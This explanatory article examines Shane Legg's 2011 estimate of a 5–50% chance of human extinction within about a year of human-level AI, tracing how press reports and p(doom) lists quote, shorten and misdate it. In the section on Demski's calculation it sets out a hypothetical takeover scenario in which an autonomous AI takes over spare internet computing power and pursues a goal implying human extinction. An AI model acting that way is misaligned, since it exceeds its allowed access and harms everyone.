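# Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of extinction risk from AI: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%"

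## The 2011 interview: who asked, who answered and what else was said

In June 2011 Shane Legg, a New Zealand computer scientist who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind the year before, answered eight questions about the risks of artificial intelligence that Alexander Kruel had emailed him. In one, Kruel asked how likely "badly done AI" was to have very bad consequences, including human extinction. Legg wrote that he did not know the probability of extinction within about a year of human-level AI ("Maybe 5%, maybe 50%") and did not think anybody had a good estimate. Kruel posted the answers on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI.

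Lists of prominent people's views on AI risk now give Legg's answer as "5–50%", under the heading p(doom). The term is shorthand for a person's probability that AI will lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects short of extinction. People who give a p(doom) differ in which of these outcomes they count, over what period and on what assumptions. A LessWrong commenter seems to have coined the term in 2009, but it became common only in 2023, and neither Kruel nor Legg used it.

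Kruel and Legg used the term "human-level AI", which means a machine roughly as capable as people across the range of cognitive tasks. Kruel did not define it for Legg. Most researchers now prefer the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for much the same thing, and Legg used both terms in his answers. In a short talk, Legg (*System Two Safety*, 2023) later described AGI as an agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things that people typically can.

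### Kruel's interview series

Kruel, who wrote on the forum as XiXiDu, ran his interview series from 2011 to 2013. LessWrong's *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* includes the text of his email to researchers. He told each of them that he wanted to learn how academics saw AGI and its possible risks. He explained that he was not a journalist, had no formal academic position, and was conducting an informal interview for a community blog. He also asked permission to publish their answers.

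The respondents are not a sample of any population. Kruel wrote first to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who never replied. He later approached reinforcement-learning researchers, the team behind IBM's Watson, the US defence research agency DARPA and various companies. The interviewees on LessWrong's list include the mathematician Timothy Gowers as well as AI professors such as Nils Nilsson and Michael Littman.

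AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), a summary of the series, counts 37 experts, most of whom apparently found it implausible that human-level AI would cause human extinction. The roboticist Brandon Rohrer put the probability below 1%. Pat Hayes answered zero and called the idea ludicrous. Pei Wang did not think it made much sense to speak of probability, and Michael Dyer, at the other extreme, was certain that humans would lose their dominance. They were answering a later wording of the question, so the comparison with Legg is rough, but even his lower figure of 5% was high for this group.

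In LessWrong's *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI*, Kruel recalls twice asking the forum for help with his questions and changing them each time, and he defends the result as neutral and to the point. During a later round, one reader warned him that the question about self-improving machines would probably not bring helpful answers and would probably make him look uninformed. Other readers and some of the experts objected to the term "human-level". Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, thought it largely meaningless, and Nilsson replaced it with the ability to do around 80% of human jobs as well as people do them. After Legg had answered, Kruel eventually changed the wording to AI "roughly as good as humans" at science, mathematics, engineering and programming.

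Later citations of Legg's interview give its date as either 17 May or 17 June 2011. June is almost certainly right, though the evidence is indirect. The dated archive on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists Kruel's interviews with the cognitive scientist Stan Franklin on 11 June and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber on 15 June. LessWrong's list of interviews has Legg directly above Schmidhuber and Schmidhuber directly above Franklin, as one would expect if Kruel added new names at the top.

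### Legg in 2011

Kruel introduced Legg as an AI researcher who had been working with Marcus Hutter on theoretical models of superintelligent machines, such as AIXI. AIXI is Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent that would learn to act well in any computable environment if it had unlimited computing power. Hutter had supervised Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, at the Dalle Molle Institute in Lugano. Legg finished it in 2008 and won a $10,000 prize for his work from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. Kruel mentioned the thesis and the prize but not DeepMind.

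DeepMind was then a year old, as Sam Shead noted in a 2017 profile of Legg, reprinted in NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. According to TIME, Legg met Demis Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London, and they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010 to develop AGI and use it to solve humanity's problems. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about the company, told the writer Yascha Mounk that Legg and Hassabis first met at a lecture on safety.

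When Legg gave his estimate in 2011, he had just started DeepMind to build the technology whose risk he was estimating. The company was still three years away from its sale to Google. A forum reader who knew only Kruel's introduction would have thought the estimate came from an academic theorist.

### The forecast of 2018, 2028 and 2050

Kruel first asked Legg by what year he would assign a 10%, 50% and 90% chance to the development of human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. A note under the question defined this assumption as no wars, no disasters, and favourable political and economic development. Legg answered "2018, 2028, 2050".

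Kruel's question repeated, word for word, one that Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, had put to the participants of an Oxford conference that January. Their form also defined a human-level machine intelligence as one that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Kruel left out this definition, and Legg's answer does not show whether he had so demanding a standard in mind.

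| Who | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, June 2011 | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Kruel's respondents, median of 20 (AI Impacts) | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Oxford conference, January 2011, median (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |

Legg expected human-level AI sooner than either group. The median Oxford participant gave it a 10% chance by the year Legg gave it 50%. Neither group is a strong basis for comparison, however. Only 35 people returned the Oxford form, about 41% of those eligible, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a large grain of salt". Kruel's medians come from the 20 of his 37 interviewees who gave a full set of dates, mostly in reply to a later wording of the question.

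Legg's forecast predated the interview. He told TIME in 2023 that it went back more than two decades, to when he was a software engineer and read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He had also published it on his blog with his reasons, which *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) quotes at length. Legg expected computers capable of 10^18 operations a second to be commonplace by 2020, after which computing power would probably no longer hold AGI back. The remaining task was to find the right algorithms. He was encouraged by the brain, which looked to him like a fairly sensible AGI design built around a system for learning from reward. The hard part was the cortex. Legg doubted that neuroscientists would explain it in time to be useful, but guessed that within ten years machine-learning methods such as deep belief networks, an early form of deep learning, would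 be powerful enough to play its role.

Al Fin disagreed. In his view, human intelligence is not algorithmic, so AI researchers have no working model to copy, and inventing something without a model usually takes longer. His objection depends entirely on the claim that algorithms cannot capture what the brain does, and he offers little argument for it beyond calling the cortex complex and often chaotic.

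Legg's 2009 blog forecast has nearly the same median as his answer to Kruel, but it gives a much lower chance of late dates. In the forecast, he placed human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% confidence interval from 2018 to 2036. He described the forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards late dates, with its peak (the mode) at 2025 and its mean at 2028. The ratio of mean to mode for such a curve is exp(3σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Counting years from 2010, the mode is 15 and the mean is 18, so σ is about 0.35 and the median is near 2027, close to the 2028 that Legg gave Kruel. The curve gives about a 1% chance of dates after 2050, compared with 10% in his answer to Kruel.

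He seems unlikely to have changed his mind in between, because on 31 December 2011 he wrote that he was leaving the forecast unchanged, including its mean and mode. More probably, he answered Kruel loosely and rounded the late date up. The discrepancy is small, but it gives some idea of how precise the other numbers in the interview are.

Kruel's last question, also from the Oxford form, was whether any milestone would make Legg expect human-level AI within five years. Answers at Oxford had included rat-level intelligence, the emulation of a monkey's brain and victory in an Oxford Union-style debate. Legg found the question difficult but suggested game playing. He thought "we'll be getting close" once a machine could learn to play a really wide range of games from raw perceptual input and carry its understanding from one game to another. In his post at the end of the year, he added that he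 expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learnt, and could also solve simple new problems. Forum readers later suggested that Gato, a DeepMind system from 2022, fit this description, about three years late.

### Speed, safety and the arms race

Kruel also asked how likely a human-level machine was to modify itself into something massively superhuman within hours, days or five years. Legg gave no probabilities. He first objected that "human level" was vague, since a real machine would be better than people at some things and worse at others, and a great deal would depend on which. He thought it more likely that the human team that understood the machine would scale it up to something significantly superhuman, after which the machine would probably start to improve itself. He could not tell how fast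 it would then improve: "Could be very fast, could be impossible". He said that even a theoretically optimal algorithm might gain less and less intelligence from each addition of computing power.

Legg did not connect this with his extinction estimate, but the two are closely related. His "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" covered roughly the first year after human-level AI. A machine that stayed near human level throughout that year would pose a very different danger from one that surpassed everyone within a week, and Legg thought nobody knew which to expect.

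Kruel also asked whether it was important to work out how to make AI provably friendly, meaning provably safe for people and their values, before trying to build AGI. Legg saw "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, and certainly not on how a human-level AI would work, so he asked how they could make it safe. He thought researchers could already do useful work on some theoretical problems, but he expected abstract analysis to be very shaky without a concrete understanding of AGI.

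A forum reader replied that understanding AGI is not the same as trying to build it. Researchers could study a class of designs, verify that it was safe, and only then explore designs within it. The distinction is fair, but the plan depends on somebody already being able to describe the class, and Legg thought that knowledge was missing. He had also distrusted the cautious route for some time. In a blog post from before DeepMind, he criticised the Singularity Institute for believing, as he understood it, that only a centrally coordinated effort towards a provably correct system could be safe. He compared this to betting on a single, heavily constrained horse. He preferred a parent organisation that would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress.

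When asked how much money the problem needed, Legg answered "Much more", but added that more money alone was unlikely to help a great deal and might even make things worse. He thought the main obstacle was cultural. The study of AGI's risks would stay on the fringe until people took seriously the idea of human-level AGI within their own lifetimes. He wrote that awareness was too low, but that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "start to secretly panic" and set off some kind of arms race.

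Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second, although he admitted to knowing little about the latter. He could rank AI first without knowing whether the probability was nearer 5% or 50%, because he only had to judge the other risks smaller. Nilsson worried more about terrorists with nuclear weapons, and David Plaisted, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, worried more about nuclear and biological weapons or a natural disaster.

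## What the answer covers: event, condition, time window and range

Legg gave his two percentages in reply to the second of Kruel's eight questions. Kruel asked what probability he assigned to "negative/extremely negative consequences as a result of badly done AI". Below the question, Kruel restated it in notation as P(negative consequences | badly done AI) and P(extremely negative consequences | badly done AI), where the vertical bar means "given". He defined "negative" as human extinction and "extremely negative" as human suffering. Kruel later told a forum reader that Legg had received both the question and the restatement.

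Legg said the answer "depends a lot on how you define things". He thought human extinction would probably happen eventually and that technology would likely play a part. But he saw a big difference between extinction "within a year of something like human level AI" and extinction within a million years. For the one-year window, he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He did not think anybody had a good estimate. If by suffering Kruel meant prolonged suffering, Legg thought it "quite unlikely".

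### Extinction and suffering

Kruel's labels rank suffering as worse than extinction. Most people would reverse that order, but Kruel's order makes sense if "suffering" means a fate worse than death, such as a long existence in misery. Legg seems to have taken it that way. He thought such suffering unlikely because he expected a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people to do so "pretty efficiently", and he did not expect anyone to deliberately design one to maximise suffering. He did not discuss a machine that had some use for people and no concern for how they felt, or a government that used a powerful machine to oppress its subjects. He gave no number for suffering, so the 5% and the 50% apply only to extinction.

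Extinction requires everyone to die. One forum reader disagreed with Legg, arguing that some humans would survive most AI disasters because almost any intelligent agent would see value in preserving history. The reader still expected humans to dwindle to a tiny fraction of one percent of the ecosystem. The argument is weak, since a machine that valued history could keep records instead of people, but it distinguishes extinction from the loss of control over the future.

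Some of Kruel's later respondents separated them too. Peter Gacs, a computer scientist, put the probability of extinction near 1%. He thought humans might well become irrelevant, but that machines would then have little need to eradicate them completely. Dyer, who was certain that humans would lose their dominance, thought their survival would depend on whether "our robot masters" decided to keep some of them around. A world in which machines controlled a few surviving humans would be an existential catastrophe in the wider sense, but Legg's percentages don't include it.

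### What "badly done" adds

Kruel asked for the probability of extinction given that somebody builds AI badly. Legg did not repeat this condition and wrote only of "something like human level AI", which could mean AI built well or badly.

If he was answering the question exactly as Kruel put it, his 5–50% applies only to badly done AI. The overall risk from human-level AI is then

P(extinction) = P(badly done) × P(extinction | badly done) + P(well done) × P(extinction | well done).

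If human-level AI has a 20% chance of being badly done, and well-done AI is harmless, the overall risk of extinction is 0.2 × 5% = 1% at the low end of Legg's range and 0.2 × 50% = 10% at the high end. The 20% is only an example, because Legg never said how likely he thought bad design was.

If he meant human-level AI in general, 5–50% is already the overall risk. Assuming well-done AI is harmless, an overall risk of 50% means that at least half of human-level AI must be badly done. If only a fifth were badly done, the risk from badly done AI would have to be 25% to produce an overall risk of 5%, and an impossible 250% to produce an overall risk of 50%.

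Legg's answer doesn't show which he meant. He had Kruel's notation in front of him, and researchers in his field read conditional probabilities routinely. But he restated the event in his own words and replaced badly done AI with human-level AI, which fits the general reading slightly better. Other respondents also did not keep to the condition. Plaisted answered that people would worry so much about the misuse of intelligent computers that they would take safeguards. That is a reason to expect little badly done AI, but it has no bearing on how dangerous such AI would be.

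Kruel had not told Legg what "badly done" meant. If it means "done badly enough to cause a disaster", disaster is certain by definition, but if it means ordinary careless engineering, the probability could be tiny. In later rounds Kruel dropped the part about suffering and defined badly done AI as AGI that could modify itself and was "not provably non-dangerous". This was clearer, but nobody knew how to prove that any AGI was safe, so almost any self-modifying AGI would count as badly done, and the two readings of Legg's answer would give nearly the same overall risk. Wang asked which discovery had ever been provably non-dangerous, and pointed out that physics, chemistry and biology had all produced known ways to cause human extinction.

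### Demski's calculation

Abram Demski, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Southern California, answered the question with the later definition. He still found it very difficult to give a number because of how "badly done AI" affects the probability. He noted that programs matching the definition arguably existed already and had done little harm, so he assumed that Kruel also meant roughly human-level AI. He then described a five-part scenario in which he thought extinction would be quite likely, and gave each part a rough probability.

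| Part of Demski's scenario | Probability |
|---|---|
| The AI is autonomous and has long-term goals | 0.1 |
| It is not socialised | 0.1 |
| It works out how to use spare computing power on the internet | 0.9 |
| It has a goal that implies human extinction | 0.5 |
| It has no peers of similar ability | 0.1 |

The product of these is 0.00045, or 0.045%. Demski's first version had an extra factor of 0.1 and came to 0.000045, until a forum reader noticed the mistake. He rounded the corrected figure up to 0.001, or 0.1%, to allow for other routes to extinction.

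The probability implied by Demski's guesses depends heavily on what "badly done" means. If it meant an AI that was not socialised, the condition would already guarantee that part of the scenario, so its factor of 0.1 would drop out of the product and the probability would rise to 0.45%. If "badly done" also meant autonomous, the probability would be 4.5%, and if it also meant without peers, 45%. The same guesses are therefore compatible with a figure below a tenth of a percent and with one close to Legg's 50%.

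Demski did not trust the result much himself. It was significantly lower than his earlier estimates, and he wondered whether he had just looked for factors that reduced the risk and multiplied them until it became small. He was right to worry, because any scenario with enough parts is improbable, even when the outcome is likely to happen some other way. His rounding gave all the other routes combined only slightly more probability than this one.

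### The first year

Legg's percentages cover roughly the first year after human-level AI. The start of that year is hard to date because he wrote only "something like" human-level AI and thought the term itself vague. Experts could easily disagree by more than a year about when such a machine had arrived.

Legg's estimate does not cover extinction after the first year, even if AI causes it. If the developers spent three years scaling up the first human-level machine themselves, as Legg expected them to do, and the result then killed everyone, the deaths would fall outside his estimate. He could therefore have given a low figure for the first year and a much higher one for the decades after it. For example, a 5% risk in each of ten years adds up to a risk of about 40% over the decade (1 − 0.95^10). He gave no sign of thinking that the risk would stay constant, but his answer is compatible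 with a large risk later.

Kruel's question specified no time period, so Legg chose his own, and other respondents chose very different ones. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011), from the same month, Kruel asked for the probability "of us being wiped out by badly done AI", and Schmidhuber replied, "Low for the next few months." Nilsson gave 0.01% for the current century and would not guess beyond it. Donald Loveland, a professor who worked on automated theorem proving, answered "Ultimately 95%", though he felt that humans were safe from an AI takeover this century. His figure also included the gradual replacement of humans by artificial life, which he regarded as a natural development.

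Kevin Korb, who taught machine learning at Monash University, told Kruel that the question needed a time frame, because the probability that humans eventually go extinct is 1. Kruel then added "within 100 years". In the final version, on LessWrong's page about the series, he also dropped the phrase "badly done AI" and asked for the probability of human extinction within 100 years as a result of self-modifying AI that is not provably non-dangerous, given that somebody creates it. By then he had fixed most of what was unclear in the question he sent Legg, but there is no sign that he sent Legg the new version.

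These differences make the respondents' answers hard to compare, but they cannot explain the whole gap between Legg and Nilsson. Legg's lower figure covers a single year, yet it is 500 times Nilsson's figure for a century. Even if it applies only to badly done AI and shrinks to 1% overall, as in the example above, it is still 100 times larger, so the two must have disagreed about the danger itself. Some forum readers found Nilsson's figure odd because he also gave a 90% chance that a human-level machine would make itself massively superhuman within five years. Another reader defended him, saying he had in mind machines built to do people's jobs, which would have less reason to take over the world.

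Legg's figures also start from the arrival of human-level AI, so they do not give the risk by any particular date. Combining them with his forecast in the same interview gives rough estimates. He gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, which implies a 2.5–25% risk of extinction by about 2029. His 90% chance by 2050 implies a 4.5–45% risk by about 2051. Both calculations assume that his percentages apply to human-level AI in general and that the danger is the same whenever that AI arrives. They also depend on the assumption in Kruel's first question that no war or other disaster interrupts progress.

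### What "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" means

Legg may have meant a range, in which case he was fairly confident that a reasonable estimate of the probability of extinction lay between 5% and 50%. He would then have considered 1% too low and 80% too high.

He may equally have been giving 5% and 50% as examples of plausible figures, in which case he might have accepted 3% or 60% as readily. Similarly, someone who says a drive will take "maybe an hour, maybe three" is not ruling out fifty minutes.

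Legg may instead have been declining to give an estimate, using the numbers to show how little he knew. He wrote "I don't know" immediately before them and said immediately after them that nobody had a good estimate, which supports this reading. He was willing to give figures elsewhere, and answered the question about dates by naming three years without hedging. Even so, the numbers are probably not arbitrary. Someone who thought the risk negligible would be unlikely to choose 5% as the low example, when others in the series answered 0.01% or zero.

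Anyone who wants a single figure from Legg has to average 5% and 50%, and the result depends on the method. The midpoint is 27.5%. The geometric mean, √(0.05 × 0.5), is 15.8%, which differs from each number by a factor of about 3.2. This seems natural for numbers that differ by a factor of ten, but the same method applied to the chances of survival, 95% and 50%, gives 68.9%, so the chances of extinction and survival don't add up to 100%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds avoids this problem. The odds of extinction are 1:19 at 5% and 1:1 at 50%, and their geometric mean is √(1/19), or about 1:4.4, which is a probability of 18.7%.

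Legg gave none of these numbers. A reader who saw only "18.7%" would think he had a fairly precise view, and could not tell his answer from an estimate based on years of study. If he was declining to estimate, the average does not measure anything he believed.

There is a good case that the range is too wide to be useful. Its ends differ by a factor of ten in probability and nineteen in odds. At 50%, extinction within a year is as likely as not, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify building the machine. At 5%, a developer might still argue that the benefits were worth the risk, or that a less careful rival would otherwise build it first. Someone deciding whether to build it would want to know which figure was closer to the truth, and Legg thought nobody could tell.

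The usual reply is that even 5% is an enormous risk. About seven billion people were alive in 2011, so a 5% chance of extinction means an expected 350 million deaths, not counting anyone born later. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, a page by a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, cites an average estimate by AI researchers of 14% for "very bad outcomes" such as extinction, and compares this to boarding a test flight that aeroplane engineers thought had a 14% chance of crashing. Most people would presumably refuse to board at 5% too.

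The reply is convincing if Legg meant that the risk was at least 5%. A wide range can still be useful when every figure in it would justify the same precautions. But if 5% was only a sample guess, or part of a refusal to guess, he set no minimum, and anyone arguing from one needs other grounds for it.

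## How the figure is repeated in the press and in p(doom) lists

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it agreed to the unusual condition of setting up a board to review the safety and ethics of the technology. Legg was not talking to the media at the time, and several writers quoted his 2011 interview instead. They were interested in his remarks about extinction in general, which came just before he gave the percentages.

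Bosker (2014) opened her Huffington Post article, *Google's New A.I. Ethics Board Might Save Humanity From Extinction*, with Legg's remark that "human extinction will probably occur" and that technology would likely play a part. She called this an ominous prediction, "more befitting a ranting survivalist than an award-winning computer scientist", and added that he considered AI the number one risk for this century. The subheading said in jest that the robot overlords were "almost certainly coming". Her opening left out the percentages and Legg's next sentence, which distinguished extinction within a year of human-level AI from extinction within a million years.

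The remark is much more alarming without that sentence, because expecting humans to go extinct within a million years is fairly ordinary. "Probably" also means more likely than not, whereas the highest figure Legg offered for the year after human-level AI was 50%. Bosker had also combined Legg's answers to two different questions, since Legg ranked AI first only when Kruel asked how it compared with other dangers. Side by side, the two quotations read like a forecast Legg never made, that AI will probably wipe out humanity this century.

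NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* repeated Bosker's opening almost word for word, but put the price of DeepMind at about $500 million, compared with her estimate of $400 million. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked whether the board was a basic precaution or a last-ditch attempt to save "humanity from extinction", the phrase in Bosker's headline. A blog connected to the New York Times reported only that Legg had noted possible negative consequences for humanity.

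Business Insider used the same quotation that December, after Demis Hassabis had discussed the ethics board with MIT Technology Review. Business Insider India's *Google Has An Internal Committee To Discuss Its Fears About The Power* (2014) introduces it by saying that Legg thinks "the team's advances could be what finishes off the human race". Legg did not mention DeepMind in the interview. He may well have thought that its research carried some of the risk, but the quoted sentence is about technology in general. The article omits his percentages and his contrast between one year and a million years.

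Sam Shead's 2017 profile of Legg in Business Insider was more careful. Shead gave Kruel's question, including its odd definitions of "negative" and "extremely negative", and then Legg's contrast between the two periods. NZEDGE's reprint ends there, just before "I don't know" and the two percentages. In 2023 TIME cited the interview for Legg's 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 but left out his extinction estimate.

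### Wikipedia's entry

People who compile p(doom) lists need a number, so they keep the percentages and drop most of the words around them. The table of 39 people in Wikipedia's article on P(doom) lists Legg's figure as "c. 5–50%" and dates it 23 May 2025. The entry's reference shows that this is the day a Wikipedia editor retrieved the interview. The reference also dates the interview to May 2011 instead of June.

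Other dates in the column are usually when the statement was made or when an article reported it, so a reader would naturally conclude that Legg gave his estimate in 2025 as chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind, the job title in his entry. With the right date, his would be the oldest dated entry in the table by eleven years. The next oldest, from Holden Karnofsky, former head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, is from August 2022. The date in the philosopher Toby Ord's entry is also later than his estimate, though by less. Wikipedia dates his 10% to October 2023, when a news article reported it, but Ord had published it in his book *The Precipice* in 2020.

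The date of Legg's estimate matters because in 2011 he was guessing about machines that nobody knew how to build. An estimate from 2025 would reflect the arrival of large language models and his years of work on AI safety. It would also be news if a senior scientist at Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction as high as 50%.

Wikipedia's editors have added notes to several entries explaining what was being estimated, but not to Legg's. For instance, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is listed at 50%. A note explains that this is his probability that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and that his figure for extinction is about 20%. Legg's range is therefore better compared with the 20%, although Legg was considering a period of about one year.

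### The pages that quote him

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* is part of the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superintelligence. It correctly dates Legg's answer to 2011, though it also gives his current job title. It reproduces Kruel's question, including "badly done AI", and keeps Legg's statement that nobody had a good estimate. The editors cut his opening remark that the answer depended on definitions, his comment about eventual extinction and the million-year comparison. They joined "within a year of something like human level AI" directly to "I don't know". This shortening is fair, because Legg's percentages did refer to that first year.

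*AI Industry Leaders*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, dates the quotation to June 2011 and keeps Legg's full distinction between extinction within a year and within a million years. But it replaces Kruel's question with a paraphrase about "human extinction level consequences of AI". The paraphrase does not mention badly done AI, so a reader would assume that Legg was estimating the risk from human-level AI in general. His answer leaves unclear whether he meant that or only the risk from badly done AI. The quotation also stops at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", omitting the next sentence, in which Legg says that nobody has a good estimate.

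| Version | Percentages | First-year window | "Badly done" | Nobody has a good estimate | Date given for the remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosker (opening) | No | No | No | No | 2011 |
| Business Insider India | No | No | No | No | None |
| NZEDGE (reprint of Shead) | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2011 |
| Wikipedia | Yes | No | No | No | 23 May 2025 |
| If Anyone Builds It | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2011 |
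| ControlAI | Yes | Yes | No | No | June 2011 |

*If Anyone Builds It* gives the most complete version of the estimate itself, but both quotation pages keep Legg's "I don't know". Wikipedia reduces that phrase to "c.", meaning "about".

### Lists without Legg

Legg does not appear in PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, which includes other risks for comparison, such as Russian roulette and a year of weekly BASE jumping. PauseAI warns that the estimates often have no stated time horizon. Legg is also absent from the May 2020 version of a database of existential-risk estimates by Aird (2020). Aird listed Kruel's interviews as a possible source but noted that he had not looked into them yet.

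AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a third list that omits Legg, has two columns that would prevent most of the problems with his Wikipedia entry. "What is Estimated?" describes the event. "Most Recent?" records whether a figure is the person's latest known estimate, and whether it is an overall best guess or depends on some condition.

In this format, Legg's entry would list the year as 2011 and the event as "human extinction within about a year of something like human-level AI", perhaps with a note that Kruel had asked about badly done AI. To fill in the last column, the compiler would have to check whether Legg has given a later estimate. Even if he hasn't, the answer might be "no", because his figure assumes that human-level AI exists.

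AI Impacts lists two estimates that Ord gave in 2020. One is a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120. The other is a 20% chance that humanity would not survive in charge of its future if somebody created something more intelligent than people this century. Ord thought there was about a 50% chance that somebody would, which reduces the 20% to 10%. Wikipedia gives only the 10%, which allows for the possibility that nobody builds such an AI. Legg's 5–50% does not allow for that possibility, so Ord's 20% is the better comparison. Aird avoids this mismatch by keeping conditional estimates on a separate sheet.

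### Three people at 5–50%

Two other people in Wikipedia's table have the same range as Legg: Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch and former interim chief executive of OpenAI.

Aaronson gave his range in an interview in October 2026. According to the note on his entry, the range depends on the definition of doom and covers "all kinds of scenarios where humans doom themselves" in which AI plays a causal role. The note mentions no time limit, so Aaronson's figure could include a nuclear war that an AI system helped to start decades from now, which Legg's would not. Aaronson's range is also wide at least partly because "doom" can mean different things, while Legg had a fairly definite event in mind and did not know how likely it was.

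In 2023 Aaronson gave a figure of 2%, which AI Impacts records as his estimate of the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. His 2026 figure was higher, but he was answering a broader question, so the two percentages alone do not show how much more worried he had become, if at all.

Shear's entry of 5–50% has no date and no note. ControlAI quotes him as saying in June 2023 that something much smarter than people would be "intrinsically pretty dangerous". This suggests he was thinking of superintelligent machines, but it doesn't show whether he meant extinction or over what period. There is no good reason to treat his range as agreement with Legg.

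### Arguments about p(doom)

P(doom) estimates attracted wide public attention in September 2026. On 9 September, CNBC published an article in which experts responded to a researcher's warning that AI had a more than 10% chance of "killing all humans". Wikipedia cites the article for the estimate by Evan Hubinger, alignment lead at Anthropic, and notes that his figure of more than 10% refers to extinction within the next decade. On the same day, the software engineer known as 15 posted a p(doom) below 1% without defining it. The next day, 15 explained that this was the probability that AI would make humans extinct by 2100, allowing for human intervention.

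King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, argued that people worried about AI should stop using the term. His first objection is that it has too many meanings. It may refer to AI killing everyone within ten years or within two centuries, or to everyone dying shortly after the arrival of AGI or of superintelligence, and King thought there were about ten other possibilities. Legg's estimate roughly fits the AGI meaning, while the podcast host Lex Fridman apparently means the probability that AI ever kills everyone. Wikipedia lists Fridman's 10% in the same column as Legg's range, which covers a single year.

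People can also give the same probability while expecting different outcomes. As *Taboo P(doom)* points out, one person may mean extinction and another a slow loss of control in which nobody dies, and these outcomes probably call for different precautions.

King's other objections are about persuasion. He argued that most people find explicit probabilities strange and become even more suspicious when someone uses them to support a strange claim about AI. He also thought that p(doom) had become a sign of membership among people concerned about AI, which made them easier to dismiss as a group. Neither objection applies to Legg, who was answering a question that asked for a probability. His figure is still ambiguous, but a compiler could remove most of the ambiguity by adding a column to the list.

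*If Anyone Builds It* makes a different criticism in a footnote to the page that quotes Legg. A single probability, it argues, does not show whether the speaker thinks people can't prevent a catastrophe or thinks they can but won't. Readers who assume the first when most experts mean the second may stop trying to prevent a preventable disaster. The footnote also criticises people in Silicon Valley for trading p(doom) numbers like baseball cards, but it still treats the numbers as evidence that experts see a genuine emergency.

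Legg did not say what precautions he was assuming. Three 2019 estimates by the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave, listed by AI Impacts, suggest how much precautions can matter. Gleave put the chance that AI would cause a significant risk of harm at 60–70% with no safety work, 30–40% with a moderate amount and 10–20% in the best case. Aird left these figures out of his main database because he could not tell whether Gleave meant harm itself or only a risk of it.

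The usual defence of p(doom) is that it starts a useful conversation. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends asking people who develop AI at leading companies for their figure. It argues that an answer below 1% suggests they do not know the arguments, that someone who answers 80% is ready to discuss what to do, and that either answer leads to the question "why?". The host of the interview show *Doom Debates* makes a similar case. He says that more than a third of his guests answer outside the range from 10% to 90%, often with a figure such as 0.1%, and that their views on policy often follow from this. He accepts that the question may yield only about one bit of information, which is whether the answer falls inside that range.

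This is a good reason to ask people for a number, but a weaker reason to list numbers they gave years ago, because a reader of Wikipedia cannot ask Legg why he chose his. His answer also includes one figure below 10% and one above, so it does not settle even the simple question the host considers useful.

Aird made a better case for lists in a post for Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies existential risk. He noticed that people kept citing the same informal survey from a 2008 conference, in which the median participant gave a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Anyone who knows only one estimate is likely to rely on it too heavily. Aird hoped a large collection would keep any single estimate from dominating readers' views and show them how much the estimators disagreed. He also thought rough numbers were probably better than words like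 "plausible".

Aird admitted that many of the estimates were quick guesses and that the people who made them tended to be unusually worried about extinction. He also warned that many had probably seen one another's figures, so twenty similar estimates might contain much less information than twenty independent ones. Legg's answer therefore has some value in a modern list, because none of the estimates published since 2011 could have influenced it, though a reader who believes Wikipedia's date would assume that they could have.

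## What Legg has said about AI risk since 2011

Legg does not appear to have repeated, revised or withdrawn his 2011 estimate. No later probability from him has been found for extinction or any wider catastrophe, although Wikipedia's date of May 2025 makes it look as though he had renewed the estimate. He has several times restated his forecast of when AGI will arrive, and he still describes its dangers as serious.

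After Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, Kruel asked Legg for a follow-up interview. Legg replied that the company was not doing any media, so Kruel posted the questions he had wanted to ask. The first was whether Legg's opinion of the risks of AGI had changed since 2011. Others were about Google's new ethics board and whether Legg thought Google would create an AGI. Kruel hoped Legg might answer later, but there is no sign that he did.

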